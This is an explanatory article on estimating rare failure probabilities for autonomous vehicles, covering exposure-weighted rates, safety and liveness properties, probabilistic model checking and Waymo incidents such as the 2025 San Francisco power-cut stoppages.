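# Estimating the Probability of Rare Failures from Mathematical Models: Autonomous-Vehicle Collisions and Similar Events

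## What a failure probability is and where the number can come from

A failure probability is the chance that a defined bad event happens during a stated amount of use, such as one in ten million per mile. The amount of use must be stated because "one in ten million" alone could refer to a mile, a trip or a car's whole life. Engineers estimate failure probabilities for nuclear plants and aircraft, and now that companies run autonomous vehicles (cars that drive themselves) on public roads, researchers are trying to do the same for their collisions.

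The failures people care about most are rare, so a company cannot learn how often its car will kill someone by counting deaths before the car goes into service. One alternative is to build a system model, which is a mathematical description of the machine, its surroundings and the chance events that affect them. Analysts then use the model to calculate or simulate how often the failure would occur. How much to trust the result depends on what went into the model and on what kind of number the result is.

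### Per trip, per hour, per mile

People often mix up failure probabilities and failure rates. A failure probability lies between 0 and 1. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as crashes per million miles, and it can be larger than 1. If the rate λ stays constant, and one failure does not make the next more or less likely, then the probability of at least one failure over an exposure t is

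1 − e^(−λt)

which is almost exactly λt as long as λt is small. For rare failures over short exposures the two numbers therefore coincide, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, openly use "failure rate" for both.

A car that averages 30 miles per hour and has 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, or one in 100,000 hours, has about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per mile. Multiplying that rate by distance gives a probability of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ for a ten-mile trip. Multiplying the rate by distance or time doesn't give the probability over long exposures. In 100,000 hours the expected number of accidents is one, but the probability of at least one is 63%, because some fleets driving that many hours would have two or three accidents and others none.

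Both assumptions in that example can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate as a workable approximation, but concede that it may not hold because makers keep changing the software and road conditions vary. The average speed matters because it affects how the risks of different roads compare. *Safety validation of automated road transport systems* (2022), a study by the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate (DGITM), gives 1.03 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per vehicle-kilometre on motorways and 5.07 × 10⁻⁹ on national roads, nearly five times as many. If traffic averages 110 km/h on motorways and 70 km/h on national roads, the rate per hour is only about three times as high on national roads. The directorate declined to publish hourly rates because the conversion needs strong assumptions about speed.

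### How small the numbers are

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) write in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* that an autonomous vehicle would have to stay below 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour to match the average German driver. They credit the figure to a German ethics commission's 2017 report. Zhao and colleagues, at City, University of London and Heriot-Watt University, use 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile to illustrate what a successful autonomous vehicle might achieve. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of automated driving systems. As adopted in 2022, it gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion in a footnote, and manufacturers may use another metric if they can justify it.

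| Figure | Event | Per hour | Per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average German driver, from Popov and colleagues | accident | 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ * |
| Illustration by Zhao and colleagues | crash | 3 × 10⁻⁶ * | 10⁻⁷ |
| US human drivers in 2013, from Zhao and colleagues | fatality | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ * | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Indicative EU criterion, European Commission | fatality | 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ * |

\* Converted at an assumed 30 miles per hour.

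The rows count different events, and that matters more than the choice of hours or miles. *Traffic accidents Long term series*, from the German federal statistics office, Destatis, lists 2,512,697 police-recorded accidents in 2024. Of these, 290,701 injured or killed someone, and 2,770 people died. There were thus about 900 times as many accidents as deaths in the same traffic. Popov and colleagues don't specify the severity of the accidents in their German figure of 10⁻⁵. My guess is that it refers to accidents with injuries. If so, at roughly 105 such accidents per death, it corresponds to about 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which would agree well with the EU criterion.

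### The number is an average

A car's crash rate depends on the conditions in which it drives. Makers design an autonomous vehicle for an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is supposed to drive itself. Some of these conditions are much more dangerous than others. The exposure distribution describes how often each occurs in real use, and the overall failure probability is the average across conditions, weighted by that distribution.

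Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a keynote talk, writes this as a sum. If a fraction w₁ of all miles falls in condition 1, where the crash probability per mile is p₁, and so on, then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Popov illustrates the point with five unnamed conditions and invented probabilities that are much worse than any real car's. The table below averages these probabilities over the mix of conditions that the example assumes at the start, and over the hundred miles that two of its cars, labeled A and B here, then drive.

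| Condition | Crash probability per mile | Assumed mix | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0066 | 10% | 7% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 10% | 9% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 40% | 45% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Average | | 0.0023 | 0.0021 | 0.0042 |

The two cars have the same design and software, but B is twice as likely to crash on a given mile only because of where it drives.

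Suppose that neither car crashes in its hundred miles, and that an analyst uses B's miles to update both the five probabilities and the expected mix. All five probabilities fall slightly, but the estimated average for B rises from 0.0023 to 0.0030 because B spent so much time in the worst condition. An analyst who tracked only total miles and total crashes would have lowered the estimate.

This is also why a figure from one place does not carry over to another. In the French data, even human drivers' crash rate depends heavily on the type of road. A human benchmark, meaning the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, has to reflect the same mix of conditions as the vehicle's own figure, or the comparison misleads. In its comments on the draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for acceptance criteria based on recent accident data for the area and service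 in question, and warned against, for example, judging a valet-parking system by decades-old national totals. This is good advice but hard to follow. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) concedes in its guidance on the rules that breaking crash data down to match a particular ODD "is not simple".

### Three sources

A number like those above can come from a record of use, from people's judgement or from a system model.

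When a system has a record of use, analysts can estimate its failure rate by dividing the failures so far by the exposure so far, such as miles driven. For a few operators this now works quite well. Teoh and colleagues, as cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. However, few operators publish the exposure figures this calculation needs. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) lists 254 Waymo crashes in San Francisco, 186 in Los Angeles, 134 in Phoenix and 74 in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026, but without the miles driven in each city, we cannot tell which had the highest crash rate. Even with mileage, the comparison with human drivers depends on geography, operating conditions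 and how the analysts built the human benchmark, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026). A record also exists only once the vehicle is on the road, and how much a given number of crash-free miles proves is a separate statistical question.

When failure records are scarce, analysts can ask people who know the system to estimate the probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends formal protocols for this because experts' estimates are prone to bias. Popov is warier of expert judgement for autonomous vehicles because their perception and planning rely on machine learning, often without a formal specification to check against, and retraining can change the parts an expert has just assessed.

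The remaining source is a system model, which depends on the other two. Its parameters come largely from records, and somebody has to decide what to include. Touzet and colleagues write that quantifying risk always involves some judgement. A system model lets people write those judgements down so that others can challenge them one at a time.

### From a stopped obstacle to a number

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle, such as a broken-down van or the last car in a queue. The car's perception software, which uses signals from cameras and other sensors to build a picture of the objects around the car, must detect the obstacle while there is still room to brake, or the car will hit it. This situation is ordinary enough that the EU regulation includes a stopped vehicle ahead in its table of events, with "decelerate, stop" as the response.

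Estimating a failure probability from a mathematical model takes five steps: defining the event, modeling the car and its surroundings, setting the parameters, calculating the probability or estimating it by simulation, and stating the uncertainty.

To define the event, an analyst must decide whether a gentle touch counts as a collision or only a hard impact does, and whether to state the probability per approach to an obstacle or per mile of driving. Multiplying a probability per approach by the number of obstacles per mile gives a rate per mile. The event can also be written in formal logic so that a computer can check for it. Popov and colleagues leave out accidents that even perfect automation could not avoid. This is reasonable for a designer, but it makes their results look better in comparison with police statistics, which may well include such accidents.

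The next part is the system model, which for the stopped van needs at least the distance to the van, the car's speed, its braking, and a description of when the software detects obstacles. Popov and colleagues built a more detailed model for driving through and between intersections. In their model, hazards appear at random, and the car detects each one promptly, late or not at all. A hazard may still lead to an accident after the car detects it, and an undetected one may resolve itself, for example because the vehicle ahead speeds up.

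The difficulties usually start at the third step. Popov and colleagues took the rates at which a car moves between driving conditions from recordings of human drivers. Their system model has 56 possible transitions between conditions; seven never occurred in the data, and four more occurred between one and four times. They had no suitable data for other parameters, such as how often a promptly detected hazard still leads to an accident, so they tried a range of values to see which parameters mattered. In the stopped-van case, the chance that the software misses the van at a given distance is hard to estimate because a very good system will rarely miss it.

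Simulated traffic has a similar problem. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a simulator whose other road users behave like recorded human drivers. Dangerous moments are so rare in the recordings that the simulator's crashes may still not match real crash statistics. The remedy is to adjust how often the simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the crash types match, assuming for simplicity that crashes rise in proportion to mistakes. This seems sensible, but agreement with those statistics is then no longer evidence that the simulator is right.

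For the fourth step, an analyst can compute the probability directly if the system model is simple enough, or run the model many times with random inputs and count the collisions. Both methods must use the exposure distribution. Test engineers tend to pick difficult scenarios, so the share of test runs that end in a crash is not a failure probability. JRC's guidance therefore calls for weighting simulated scenarios by how often they occur in the ODD.

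### Chance and ignorance

The last step is to state the uncertainty, which is of two kinds that a single probability does not show separately. Someone who knew for certain that a car has 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour still could not say whether it will crash tomorrow. Popov calls this aleatory uncertainty, which is chance variation in the world that remains even when the rate is known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the world, such as not knowing whether the rate is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, and evidence can reduce it.

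The difference is easy to miss because the two can give the same figure. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a car's rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the system model has missed something and the rate is 10⁻⁴. The average is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from the pessimistic case. For a single passenger on a single trip, the risk is the same as in a car with a known rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. For a fleet that drives a million hours, the known rate would lead the operator to expect about eleven accidents, give or take a few. With the uncertain rate, the likely outcome is about one accident, but there is a 10% chance of about a hundred. This uncertainty does not average out over the fleet, because any mistake in the model applies to every car.

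Extra simulation runs reduce the random error from counting simulated collisions, but they don't reduce uncertainty about the parameters. They also don't reduce model error, the difference between what the system model implies and what the real car does. For example, if the model leaves out that low sun can blind a camera, no number of runs will reveal the collisions this causes.

Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting uncertainty can be wide. Once a fleet has driven enough to measure its accident rate within narrow limits, they write, counting accidents gives a more precise answer than feeding the same data through their system model. They consider the model useful earlier, when designers have to decide how reliable each part of the car must be, or when a company wants a first estimate for a country where its cars have never driven.

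## Safety and liveness properties, with and without probabilities

A failure probability is only as clear as the definition of the failure, which must be in a form a computer can check. Computer scientists have worked on such definitions since the 1970s, originally to prove that programs do what they should. They distinguish safety requirements (something bad never happens) from liveness requirements (something good eventually happens). A limit on collisions is only a safety requirement, which is a problem for cars because they must also reach their destinations.

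### Runs and properties

A run is one complete course of events, written as a sequence of states. For a car approaching a broken-down van, a state can be just the car's distance from the van and its speed. By convention, runs never end, so if the car parks or crashes, its last state repeats forever.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple rule for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. In each time step, the distance shrinks by the car's speed at the start of the step times the step's length. The table applies this rule, in one-second steps, to a car that starts 50 meters from the van at 10 meters per second and slows by 5 meters per second each second once it detects the van. The car detects the van at second 1 in the "gets past" and "stays put" runs and never detects it in the "hits" run.

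| Second | Gets past | Hits | Stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| 1 | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| 2 | 30 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| 3 | 25 m | 20 m | 25 m |
| 4 | 25 m | 10 m | 25 m |
| 5 | 25 m | 0 m | 25 m |
| Later | drives around the van at second 40, arrives after 12 minutes | 0 m forever | 25 m forever |

A property is a set of runs, namely all the runs that meet some requirement. "The car never hits the van" is a set that includes "gets past" and "stays put" but not "hits". Cleaveland and colleagues add a margin and require the car to stay more than 5 meters away during its approach, which they write as

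□ (d > 5)

where d is the distance and the box means "at every step". The notation is linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about runs.

### Two kinds of property

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" to programming in *Proving the correctness of multiprocess programs* (1977), borrowing them from the theory of Petri nets, a diagram notation for systems in which several things happen at once. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining liveness* (1985).

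A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in P. "Never hits the van" is a safety property because the first five seconds of the "hits" run are enough to establish a violation, whatever happens next.

P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P. "Arrives eventually" is a liveness property. The "stays put" run violates it, but an observer could never be sure of this. The run's first five seconds match those of the "gets past" run, and its first week matches that of a run in which the car sets off on the eighth day.

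The "hits" run does not refute "arrives eventually" after five seconds, even though a wrecked car will not arrive. The definition allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including ones that no real car could produce. Whether a requirement is a safety or a liveness property therefore doesn't depend on which car has to meet it.

A finite observation can confirm that the car eventually arrives, but not that it never hits anything. It can neither confirm nor refute some other liveness properties, such as "the car always gets moving again after a stop".

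### Every property combines the two

Many useful requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The car arrives without ever hitting anything" is not a liveness property, because nothing that happens after a collision can make up for it. It is not a safety property either, because the "stays put" run violates it even though arrival never becomes impossible. Alpern and Schneider proved that every such requirement can be split into a safety property and a liveness property, so that a run meets the requirement exactly when it meets both.

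To prove this, take any property P, and let C be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can be continued to a run in P. C is a safety property, because a run outside C has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, and every continuation of that beginning is also outside C. Now let L be the set of all runs in P and all runs outside C. L is a liveness property, because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is, every continuation is outside C and therefore in L. A run in both C and L must be in P, because the only runs in L that are not in P are outside C.

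For "arrives without ever hitting anything", C is "never hits anything" and L is "arrives without hitting anything, or hits something". The split isn't unique, and most engineers would choose the simpler "arrives eventually" as the liveness part, which works equally well.

Separating safety from liveness is useful mainly because they need different proofs. To prove a safety property, engineers look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the system can break. Some formal driving rules come with a collision-avoidance proof of this type. To prove a liveness property, engineers look for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of intersections left on the route.

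### A deadline turns liveness into safety

"Arrives within 30 minutes" is a safety property, although it sounds like a stricter version of the liveness property "arrives eventually". The bad event is that the car has not arrived after 30 minutes, and a run of just over 30 minutes is enough to show it.

A deadline makes probabilities easier to estimate by simulation, because a simulation has to stop at some point and a deadline ensures that every simulated trip ends in a definite success or failure. Cleaveland and colleagues consider only requirements that a finite run can refute. Their car always either stops or collides, so the number of steps has an upper limit. The drawback of a deadline is that someone must choose it, and a car that arrives just after it counts the same as one that never arrives.

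### Adding probabilities

A single run either meets a requirement or doesn't, but "the chance of a collision is at most one in a thousand" is a statement about all the runs a system might produce and how likely each is, so one collision doesn't refute it. The decomposition theorem therefore applies only to the collision event, not to the bound on its probability.

To attach probabilities to runs, analysts often use a Markov chain, a system model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. They can then state requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The chance of a collision within T steps is at most p if

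P≤p [ F≤T collision ]

Here F means "at some point", the subscript T limits how many steps count, and P≤p means that the probability of what stands in the brackets is at most p. With one-second steps, a requirement that the car arrive within 30 minutes at least 99% of the time becomes

P≥0.99 [ F≤1800 arrived ]

PCTL formulas can also contain one another. "Whenever the car stops, there is at least a 98% chance that it moves again within two minutes" is

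P≥1 [ G ( stopped → P≥0.98 [ F≤120 moving ] ) ]

where G means "at every step" and the arrow means "implies". An algorithm can check such formulas against a finite Markov chain without simulating any runs.

### A collision bound needs a stated exposure

If the limit T is missing, a bound on collisions is useless. Take a car with a constant 10⁻⁷ collisions per mile, the figure that Zhao and colleagues use to illustrate a successful autonomous vehicle. The formula 1 − e^(−λt) gives these chances of at least one collision:

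| Miles driven | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.095 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.63 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.99995 |
| No limit | 1 |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's fleet has driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. A car a thousand times worse, with 10⁻⁴ collisions per mile, would have a 63% chance of a collision in 10,000 miles, but over an endless run its chance is also exactly 1. The probability of never colliding is therefore zero for both cars, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

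This depends on the rate staying constant. If software updates halved the collision rate every million miles, starting from 10⁻⁷ per mile, the expected number of collisions over an endless run would be about 0.14, and the chance of ever having one about 13%. Nobody can guarantee that a rate will keep halving forever, so in practice the bound has to be for a stated exposure, such as one trip, one year or the fleet's planned mileage.

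### When the exact probabilities don't matter

Liveness behaves differently over endless runs. Suppose the car has stopped behind the van and needs a gap in oncoming traffic, which appears in any given second with probability q. The chance that the car is still waiting after n seconds is (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero for any q above zero. The average wait is ten seconds with q = 0.1 and over eleven days with q = 0.000001, but the car eventually gets past with probability 1 in both cases.

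In a finite Markov chain, whether an event eventually happens with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. If the event is still possible from every state the chain can reach before it happens, then there is a number of steps m and a probability ε > 0 such that, from any of those states, the event happens within m steps with probability at least ε. The probability that it has not happened after km steps is then at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

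If a fault that permanently immobilizes the car can also occur in any second of the wait, the car is no longer certain to get past on its own, however unlikely the fault is. If the chance per second is 0.1 for a gap and 0.001 for the fault, the car gets past on its own with probability 0.1/0.101, or about 99%.

So an analyst can be wrong about every number in such a model and still be right that the car gets moving with probability 1, provided that no possible transition is missing. The probability of a collision within T steps, however, changes with the numbers. Methods that allow for uncertain numbers must distinguish unlikely transitions from impossible ones. Cleaveland and colleagues give each transition a range of probabilities whose lower end is above zero unless the transition is impossible. This keeps the set of possible transitions the same for all values in the ranges, which their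 algorithms require.

The word "finite" matters as well. For example, cars waiting for a remote operator's help might form a queue with no limit on its length. In each step, one car joins the queue with probability a, or one leaves with probability b. If a is no larger than b, the queue eventually empties with probability 1. If a is larger, a queue of one car has only a b/a chance of ever emptying. The possible transitions are the same in both cases, so whether the queue is certain to empty depends on the values of a and b. A real fleet is finite, so its queue would eventually empty even under overload, but the wait could be very long.

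### Why a collision bound needs a partner

A car that never moves causes no collisions, so it meets any bound on causing them. Stating the bound per mile doesn't help, because the rate is undefined for a car that travels no miles. The model of Cleaveland and colleagues has the same gap on a smaller scale. It counts a run as a success if the car stops before the obstacle, and it doesn't cover what the car does afterwards or roads without obstacles. Perception software that reported an obstacle in every camera image would presumably score very well but be useless on the road.

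A collision bound therefore needs a second requirement about progress. "Arrives eventually" would be the pure liveness version, but as the eleven-day wait shows, it is too weak to be of much use to a passenger. A deadline with a probability works better, even though it is no longer strictly a liveness property. It's tempting to merge the two requirements into one formula:

P≥0.99 [ no collision U≤1800 arrived ]

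where U means "until", so that the car must arrive within 30 minutes and have no collision before then. However, this would let a car crash on 1% of its trips as long as it was punctual on the rest. The tolerable chance of a collision is far smaller than the tolerable chance of being late, so the two requirements need separate limits.

Safety and liveness also trade off against each other. Suppose the perception software gives every object a score and the car brakes when the score exceeds a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for harmless things such as shadows and plastic bags and 6 for real obstacles. A trip takes 20 minutes, the car passes a hundred harmless things, and each needless stop adds a minute. All of these numbers are invented.

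| Braking threshold | Chance of missing a real obstacle | Needless stops per trip | Chance of arriving within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.13 | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 0.00003 | 2.3 | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.0000003 | 16 | 6.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 makes a miss about forty times less likely and delays the passenger by roughly two minutes. Lowering it again makes a miss another hundred times less likely, but the car is nearly always late. The extra braking also carries some risk, because a car that brakes for a shadow may get hit from behind. Better perception eases the conflict. If real obstacles scored 8 on average, a threshold of 3 would give the fewest misses and the fewest needless stops in the table.

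### Robotaxis in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote operator to confirm that it may cross and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, operators took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point, and together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

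The commission set the two-minute limit by defining a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. This in effect adds a deadline to the requirement that the car move again, so a finite record can show that the requirement was broken. Without the deadline, the evening looks much better, because over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo also cautions that the count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, and that it is not always possible to tell whether a car needed help. Waymo had earlier reported in a blog post that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

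The delays still affected other people. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), summarizing a city hearing in March 2026, reported that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which looks like a confusion of stops with cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. But its count of 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand matches Waymo's percentage almost exactly.

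Stopping can also create the danger it is meant to avoid. Fortune described cars that stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so someone may have to free particular cars first. The stops were not independent, because all the cars shared one pool of operators. Gioino (2026) reported another large simultaneous stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026, when more than a hundred Baidu robotaxis froze, trapping passengers for up to two hours.

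Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and that it would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively". If that information is good, the change is like the better perception in the invented example and need not make the cars more dangerous, but if it is poor, the change only makes them less cautious.

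Waymo had already run into the opposite problem that autumn. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, concerns a feature meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict others' behavior, some of them stopped for a school bus, wrongly classified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Nobody was hit, but police issued 12 citations, and Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars. The fix prioritizes staying stopped over clearing the way. It may not have been enough, because the regulator began examining it in November 2026 and found that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

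Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had driven into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eleven such incidents between October 1 and November 9, none with a collision. Waymo's remedy for now is to keep its cars off freeways. This meets any bound on freeway collisions because the cars never drive there, just as a parked car meets the bound by not driving.

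## Calculating the probability from a state model

If the system model is a Markov chain, a computer can calculate the probability of a collision from the transition probabilities without simulating any runs. For a small model, the calculation is easy by hand. The hard parts are deciding what a state must contain and finding the transition probabilities, and a mistake in either can make the answer wrong by a factor of thousands.

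### Three chances to see the van

Consider again the car that approaches a broken-down van at 10 meters per second and slows by 5 meters per second each second once it detects the van. If the software detects the van at 20 meters, the car stops with 5 meters to spare, but detecting it at 10 meters is too late. Suppose the software looks once a second, starting at 40 meters. It then has three chances to detect the van in time, at 40, 30 and 20 meters. Suppose also that it misses the van with probability 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 at these distances, since nearer objects are easier to detect.

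A Markov chain for this approach needs five states:

| State | If the software detects the van | If it misses the van |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m, full speed | stopped (0.9) | 30 m (0.1) |
| 30 m, full speed | stopped (0.99) | 20 m (0.01) |
| 20 m, full speed | stopped (0.999) | collision (0.001) |
| Stopped | stays stopped | stays stopped |
| Collision | stays in collision | stays in collision |

The last two states are absorbing, which means that a car that enters them never leaves.

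Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, give the standard method for computing the probability of reaching a chosen state within a given number of steps. Let pₖ(s) be the probability that a car now in state s collides within k steps. With no steps left, p₀ is 1 in the collision state and 0 in every other state. The collision state keeps the value 1, and for the other states

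pₖ₊₁(s) = P(s, s₁) pₖ(s₁) + P(s, s₂) pₖ(s₂) + …

where P(s, s₁) is the probability of moving from s to s₁ in one step and the sum runs over all states. In words, the chance of colliding within k + 1 steps is the average of the chances of colliding within k steps from wherever the car may be next.

A car at 20 meters therefore collides within one step with probability 0.001. At 30 meters, the probability of a collision within two steps is 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵. At 40 meters, the probability within three steps is 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶. Allowing more steps does not change these probabilities, because by then the car has either stopped or crashed.

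Models with loops need a different calculation for the chance that a collision ever happens. Suppose the stopped car waits for a gap in oncoming traffic, which appears in any second with probability 0.1, and that in any second another driver hits it from behind with probability 10⁻⁶. Let x be the probability that someone ever hits the waiting car. Then

x = 10⁻⁶ + 0.899999x

because with probability 0.899999 the car is still waiting a second later, in the same position as before. The solution is x ≈ 10⁻⁵. The step-by-step method gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the first ten seconds and gets closer to 10⁻⁵ as the number of steps grows.

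A model with many such states gives one equation per state, written together as x = Ax + b. Here x holds the collision probability from each state, A holds the probabilities of moving between these states, and b holds the probabilities of moving from each state directly to a collision. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates the theorem that these equations have exactly one solution if the analyst first sets x to 0 wherever a collision is impossible. Otherwise, a state the car never leaves, such as being permanently parked, would give the equation x = x, which any number satisfies.

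If the car meets one such van every 1,000 miles, a collision probability of 10⁻⁶ per approach gives 10⁻⁹ collisions per mile. The average German driver's accident rate, about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, is 330 times higher, though it includes far more than collisions with stopped vans.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

The answer of 10⁻⁶ is correct only if a miss at 40 meters doesn't make a miss at 30 meters more likely. That is doubtful, because whatever hid the van from the software, such as unusual paint, is probably still there a second later. If each miss instead makes the next one 50% likely, the chain keeps its five states and only its transition probabilities change, because a car still at full speed at 30 meters must have missed the van at 40.

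| State | Chance of collision if misses are independent | Chance if each miss makes the next 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m, full speed | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 30 m, full speed | 0.00001 | 0.25 |
| 40 m, full speed | 0.000001 | 0.025 |

The collision probability per approach is now 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, 25,000 times higher than before. With one van every 1,000 miles, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per mile, or one collision every 40,000 miles. The car was 330 times better than the average German driver and is now about 75 times worse. To match that driver, its chance of missing again after a miss would have to be below about 6%.

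If misses are linked in this way, the software misses the van at 20 meters on at least 2.5% of all approaches, and an engineer with good records could notice that this is well above 0.001. If 0.001 is the share of all approaches with a miss at 20 meters, dependence can raise the collision probability to 0.001 at most, because every collision requires such a miss. That is still a thousand times the probability calculated by assuming independence. The larger error arises when the 0.001 comes from another source, such as test photos with few oddly painted vans.

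Linked misses are fairly easy to measure if they are common. In 10,000 approaches, the software would miss the van at 40 meters about 1,000 times, and in about 500 of those approaches it would then miss the van again. If the misses are independent, the same 10,000 approaches would contain only about ten double misses and almost certainly no triple miss. To check that the miss rate at 20 meters is still 0.001 after two misses, engineers would need about a million approaches, or a billion miles, which is also about how far the cars would have to drive to produce one collision. The model reduces the driving needed only because the analyst measures the 0.001 rate on ordinary looks at 20 meters and assumes it also holds after two misses.

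Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what causes the misses. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception software, gives the example of errors in locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain or snow can be independent of one another as long as the weather stays the same, but errors caused by the car's reflective surface keep recurring because the surface doesn't change.

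Errors that are independent within each condition become correlated when an analyst pools the conditions. Suppose that low sun raises the three miss probabilities to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 on 1% of approaches, and that the misses are independent within each condition. The miss rates over all approaches are then 0.102, 0.0109 and 0.0015, and multiplying them gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The correct probability of all three misses is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about ten times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the approaches with low sun.

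In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) studied the timing of missed detections. They connected the open-source driving software Apollo to a simulator and made the car ahead vanish from Apollo's input at random, using a Markov chain with two states, detected and missed. They could set the share of time spent in each state separately from the average length of a spell, which they varied up to ten seconds. They argue that in fast-changing surroundings, losing track of an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error over the same time. This makes sense because detectors with the same overall miss rate can have gaps of different lengths. At 15 meters per second, the fastest setting in these tests, a car travels 1.5 meters during a gap of a tenth of a second and 30 meters during a gap of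 two seconds.

### Worst cases over unknown choices

Sometimes an analyst cannot put a probability on part of the model at all. How often low sun will make a stopped van hard to see may depend on which streets the company decides to serve next year. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with choices added. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own transition probabilities. A scheduler is a rule that picks an action in every state. The algorithm finds the highest collision probability that any scheduler can produce, by solving

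x(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of P(s, a, s₁) x(s₁) + P(s, a, s₂) x(s₂) + …

*High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) lists the usual ways to solve this problem: rewriting it as a linear program, repeating the step-by-step calculation until the values settle (value iteration), or going through the possible schedulers (policy iteration).

For the van, let "clear" and "low sun" be the two actions at each look. The worst-case scheduler picks low sun every time, which gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0015. This upper bound holds however often the sun is low, but it is roughly a hundred times the average of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ that applies if low sun affects 1% of approaches. The bound is therefore less useful when the allowed choices are more extreme.

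Choices also arise from rounding. Modelers divide distance and speed into cells to give the computer a finite number of states, and a car in one cell may end up in any of several cells a second later. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, treat the next cell as an unknown choice, so that the worst case covers every distance and speed within the current cell.

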